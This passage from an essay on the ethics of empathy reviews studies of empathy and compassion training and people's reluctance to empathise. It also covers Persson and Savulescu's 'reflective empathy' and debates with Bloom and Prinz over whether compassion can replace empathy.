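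It is also unclear whether the shared distress moved the donors directly or by making them concerned. In *Empathic concern drives costly altruism*, participants could give up money to reduce a stranger's pain. Those who generally felt more concern for others gave up more, but those more prone to personal distress did not. This fits Batson's view that shared feeling leads people to help only by making them concerned.

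### Training in shared pain, then in compassion

Bloom's hope of replacing empathy with compassion relies heavily on work by the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues, including the French Buddhist monk Matthieu Ricard. When Bloom met Ricard at a conference and admitted he was writing a book against empathy, Ricard told him the point was too obvious to write about.

In *Differential pattern of functional brain plasticity after compassion and empathy training*, Klimecki, Singer and colleagues (2014) trained 25 women who had never meditated. The women first took a six-hour course in sharing the feelings of people who suffer, and practised at home. They then took a six-hour course in compassion, which taught them to cultivate warmth and goodwill towards others. A comparison group of 28 women took two matching courses in memory techniques. The researchers scanned the women's brains while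 they watched videos of everyday scenes and of people suffering, and asked them how they felt.

After the empathy course, the women felt worse when they watched the videos, but the memory group did not. The compassion course reversed this effect and increased the women's positive feelings. Empathy training raised activity in the anterior insula and a neighbouring part of the cingulate cortex, which respond when people watch somebody else in pain. Compassion training raised activity in different regions, including the ventral striatum.

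Klimecki and colleagues make a good case that people can respond to suffering without being miserable, but their experiment has weaknesses. They did not assign the women to the two groups at random. Someone who has spent six hours learning to share pain, and then six hours learning to feel warmth, also knows what she is supposed to report. *A Systematic Review of Associations between Amount of Meditation Practice and Outcomes* reports that the women practised for an average of 99 minutes in the empathy stage and 66 in the compassion stage. It also reports that those who practised more did not change more, which is odd if the practice caused the change.

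The experiment included no helping task, so it doesn't support Bloom's claim that compassion makes people better helpers. An earlier experiment by Susanne Leiberg, Klimecki and Singer is more relevant. They gave 27 women a day of compassion training and 32 a day of memory training, again without random assignment, and the compassion group then helped more in a computer game.

Randomised trials have found more modest effects. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of compassion training on brain responses to suffering others*, divided 57 people into three groups. One followed a four-week compassion course on a phone, another took a placebo they believed was a hormone that increases compassion, and the third became more familiar with the stories of people who were suffering. The course changed the response to suffering in one of the brain regions that Klimecki and colleagues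 had identified. Familiarity did not explain the change, but expecting to become more compassionate explained part of it.

*Boosting Empathy and Compassion Through Mindfulness-Based and Socioemotional Dyadic Practice* reports that people who trained with an app, either alone or in pairs, became more compassionate towards others by 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations. An increase of that size would move an average person above roughly 60% of people. Their self-compassion grew slightly more, but Bloom argues for compassion towards others.

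### Avoiding the effort

Training works only on people who are willing to try. In 2019 Daryl Cameron and colleagues reported eleven studies, with 1,204 participants, of whether people choose to empathise. Participants looked at photographs of people and repeatedly chose between trying to feel what the person felt and describing the person's outward features, such as age and sex. They usually chose to describe. They rated empathy as harder and more unpleasant, and thought they were worse at it. When the researchers led participants to believe that they were good at empathising, the participants stopped avoiding it.

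Cameron and Payne had earlier suggested that people hold back from feeling for large groups because they fear the expense of helping. Here nobody asked for money, so the effort alone was apparently enough to put people off. If so, some of what looks like a fixed limit of empathy is reluctance, which can change. Karina Schumann, Jamil Zaki and Carol Dweck found in 2014 that people who believed empathy can grow with practice made more effort when empathising was hard. In some of their experiments they created this belief, for instance by giving people an article to read. People led to this belief listened longer to a personal story told by someone of another race, and were more willing to help cancer patients in demanding, face-to-face ways.

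People also seem reluctant to feel compassion, Bloom's alternative to empathy. In 2022 Julian Scheffer, Cameron and Michael Inzlicht offered people a choice between feeling compassion and staying detached, and they tended to choose detachment. They described compassion as even more mentally taxing than empathy, though they avoided it less when the other person was close to them. If compassion were as invigorating as Bloom says, people should have sought it out. Perhaps it becomes invigorating only with practice, but people would then need to be persuaded to start.

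### Next year's pain

Persson and Savulescu's main argument for disciplining empathy depends on treating it as imagination. If a doctor tells you that you will be in acute pain this evening, you imagine it at once and look desperately for a way out. If she tells you that the pain will come next year, you hardly imagine it at all. But you can reason that next year's pain will one day be just as real, and make yourself picture it. The more persistently you do this, the more you will care about preventing it. They add that a smoker who pictures lung cancer in this way has a better chance of quitting now.

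They think we can do the same for other people. Someone who recoils from a dirty or deformed man can reflect that his appearance doesn't make his suffering matter less, and deliberately imagine what it is like to be him. For a large group, they suggest imagining the suffering of one member picked at random and reminding ourselves that everyone else's is just as real. That way, we use reason to take account of how many people are suffering and empathy to get a sense of what they suffer. They call the result reflective empathy, and admit that it will never be as fair as it should be.

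Empathy's bias doesn't always have to be removed completely to prevent a mistake. Suppose you can have 3 units of pain at the dentist today or 10 units next week. If next week's pain moves you only a fifth as much as today's, it counts as 2, and you stay at home. If picturing it raises that to two-fifths, it counts as 4, and you go, even though you are still biased. In the waiting list case, where the girl lost three times as much as the boy gained, the doctor would leave the list unchanged if the girl's pain moved the doctor more than a third as much as the boy's. If the two children were in equal pain, however, any remaining bias could lead the doctor to favour the boy unfairly, and the doctor would need a rule.

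Voluntary imagining also has to start from some motive. Persson and Savulescu compare it to pulling yourself up by your bootstraps, because a little automatic concern prompts you to reflect, reflecting prompts you to imagine, and imagining increases your concern. This seems true of a decent person who has overlooked somebody. It offers less hope for a man who hates foreigners, because he has no wish to start. Cameron's participants avoided the effort even when they had nothing against the people in the photographs.

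Prinz thinks anger would be easier to put to good use than empathy. He suggests that we teach children to be outraged by kinds of action, such as theft and torture, and avoid thinking about particular victims, who might bias us. Persson and Savulescu reply that parents can also teach children to be outraged by people who work on Sundays. To explain why torture is wrong and working on Sunday is not, we have to mention that torture hurts someone. They also point out that an earthquake or a congenital disability gives us nobody to be angry with, although the people affected still need help.

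### Whether concern can do without empathy

Bloom could accept much of this and reply that we should instead rely on compassion directed by reason. Persson and Savulescu suspect that compassion gets its force from empathy, since compassion has the same biases. Bloom agrees that merely understanding someone's pain doesn't make us care, so they ask what else could, and object that he doesn't say.

He thinks that very young children show kindness and concern before they reliably show empathy, so empathy may grow out of compassion, or the two may be independent. Research on adults gives him some support. Among nurses, burnout was associated with personal distress but not with concern. Concern, but not personal distress, predicted who would pay to spare a stranger pain. The women in the training experiment learned to feel warmly towards people without feeling worse themselves.

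These results show that people can feel concern without distress, so we don't have to suffer with others in order to care about them. But they don't refute Persson and Savulescu, who think that empathy consists of imagining another's pain, not feeling it. Someone learning compassion is still thinking about people who suffer, and probably imagining what it is like. All the women also learned to share pain before they learned compassion, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they needed the first course. Persson and Savulescu quote a scholar of Buddhism who says that meditation helps people move quickly from feeling others' distress to acting with compassion, which suggests that they still feel the distress, but only briefly. The different patterns of brain activity don't settle whether compassion depends on empathy either, because activity in one region can set off activity in another.

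We might learn more from people who can't imagine the relevant feeling. Persson and Savulescu say that the rare people born unable to feel pain can't empathise with it. In 2006 Nicolas Danziger and colleagues tested twelve such patients. The patients recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone, but tended to underrate it in videos of accidents that gave no facial or vocal clues. So they could know that someone was in pain without ever having felt it. But their judgements of how much something hurts don't show whether they cared as much, which is the more important question here.

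Persson and Savulescu also try to explain why people sometimes help without empathy. If you grab a stranger who is about to step in front of a bus, you have no time to imagine anything. They say you act from a habit of helping, which you acquired by empathising in the past. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to test in adults, and the idea that past empathy shaped our moral rules has the same problem. At most, the evidence supports the claim that people who already care about others can keep caring with much less anguish. It doesn't support the claim that children would develop compassion without empathy.

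### Empathy as a virtue

If empathy responds to practice, perhaps we should treat it as Aristotle treated courage. A brave person has learned through long experience which dangers are worth facing, rather than simply feeling less fear. Philosophers such as Aaron Simmons have argued that empathy is a virtue. On a view of this kind, an empathic person learns whom to feel for, when, and how much. Prinz's complaints about bias would then apply to people who haven't learned empathy well, just as recklessness is a fault of people who haven't learned courage.

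Experience changes how carers respond. Yawei Cheng and colleagues found in 2007 that doctors who watched needles going into people's hands and feet didn't show the usual response in brain regions associated with pain. Helen Riess and colleagues found that patients rated doctors as more empathic after the doctors took a course in empathy. A good doctor may need both kinds of learning, to stay calm while putting in a needle and to notice afterwards that the patient is frightened.

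The philosopher Heather Battaly has denied that empathy is a virtue. One reason for doubt is that practice at empathy could make someone a more effective bully, while becoming kinder would not. A defender can answer that only well-directed empathy is a virtue, but then the direction seems to matter more than the empathy. Passos-Ferreira reports a similar exchange in which the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggested that better information could help us imagine the lives of distant strangers, and Prinz replied that, once we have that information, anger might work as well as empathy. That goes too far, because someone first has to notice that there is a stranger worth learning about. Passos-Ferreira adds that when rules conflict, a judge has to take the perspective of everyone the decision will affect.

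Virtue also takes years to learn, and a hospital can't wait for its administrators to become wise. Bloom thinks the remedy for empathy's faults lies less in changing individuals than in changing how decisions are made. Orchestras used to hire mostly men, and the judges believed that men played better. When orchestras put a screen between the judges and the players, the difference disappeared, although the judges were presumably no less sexist than before. Bloom would like similar safeguards elsewhere, such as independent ratings of what charities achieve and fixed conditions that trigger disaster relief, whoever the victims are. A hospital could likewise ensure that whoever sets the order of the waiting list never meets the patients. The doctor could then feel as much as she liked for the boy in front of her without affecting when he was treated.
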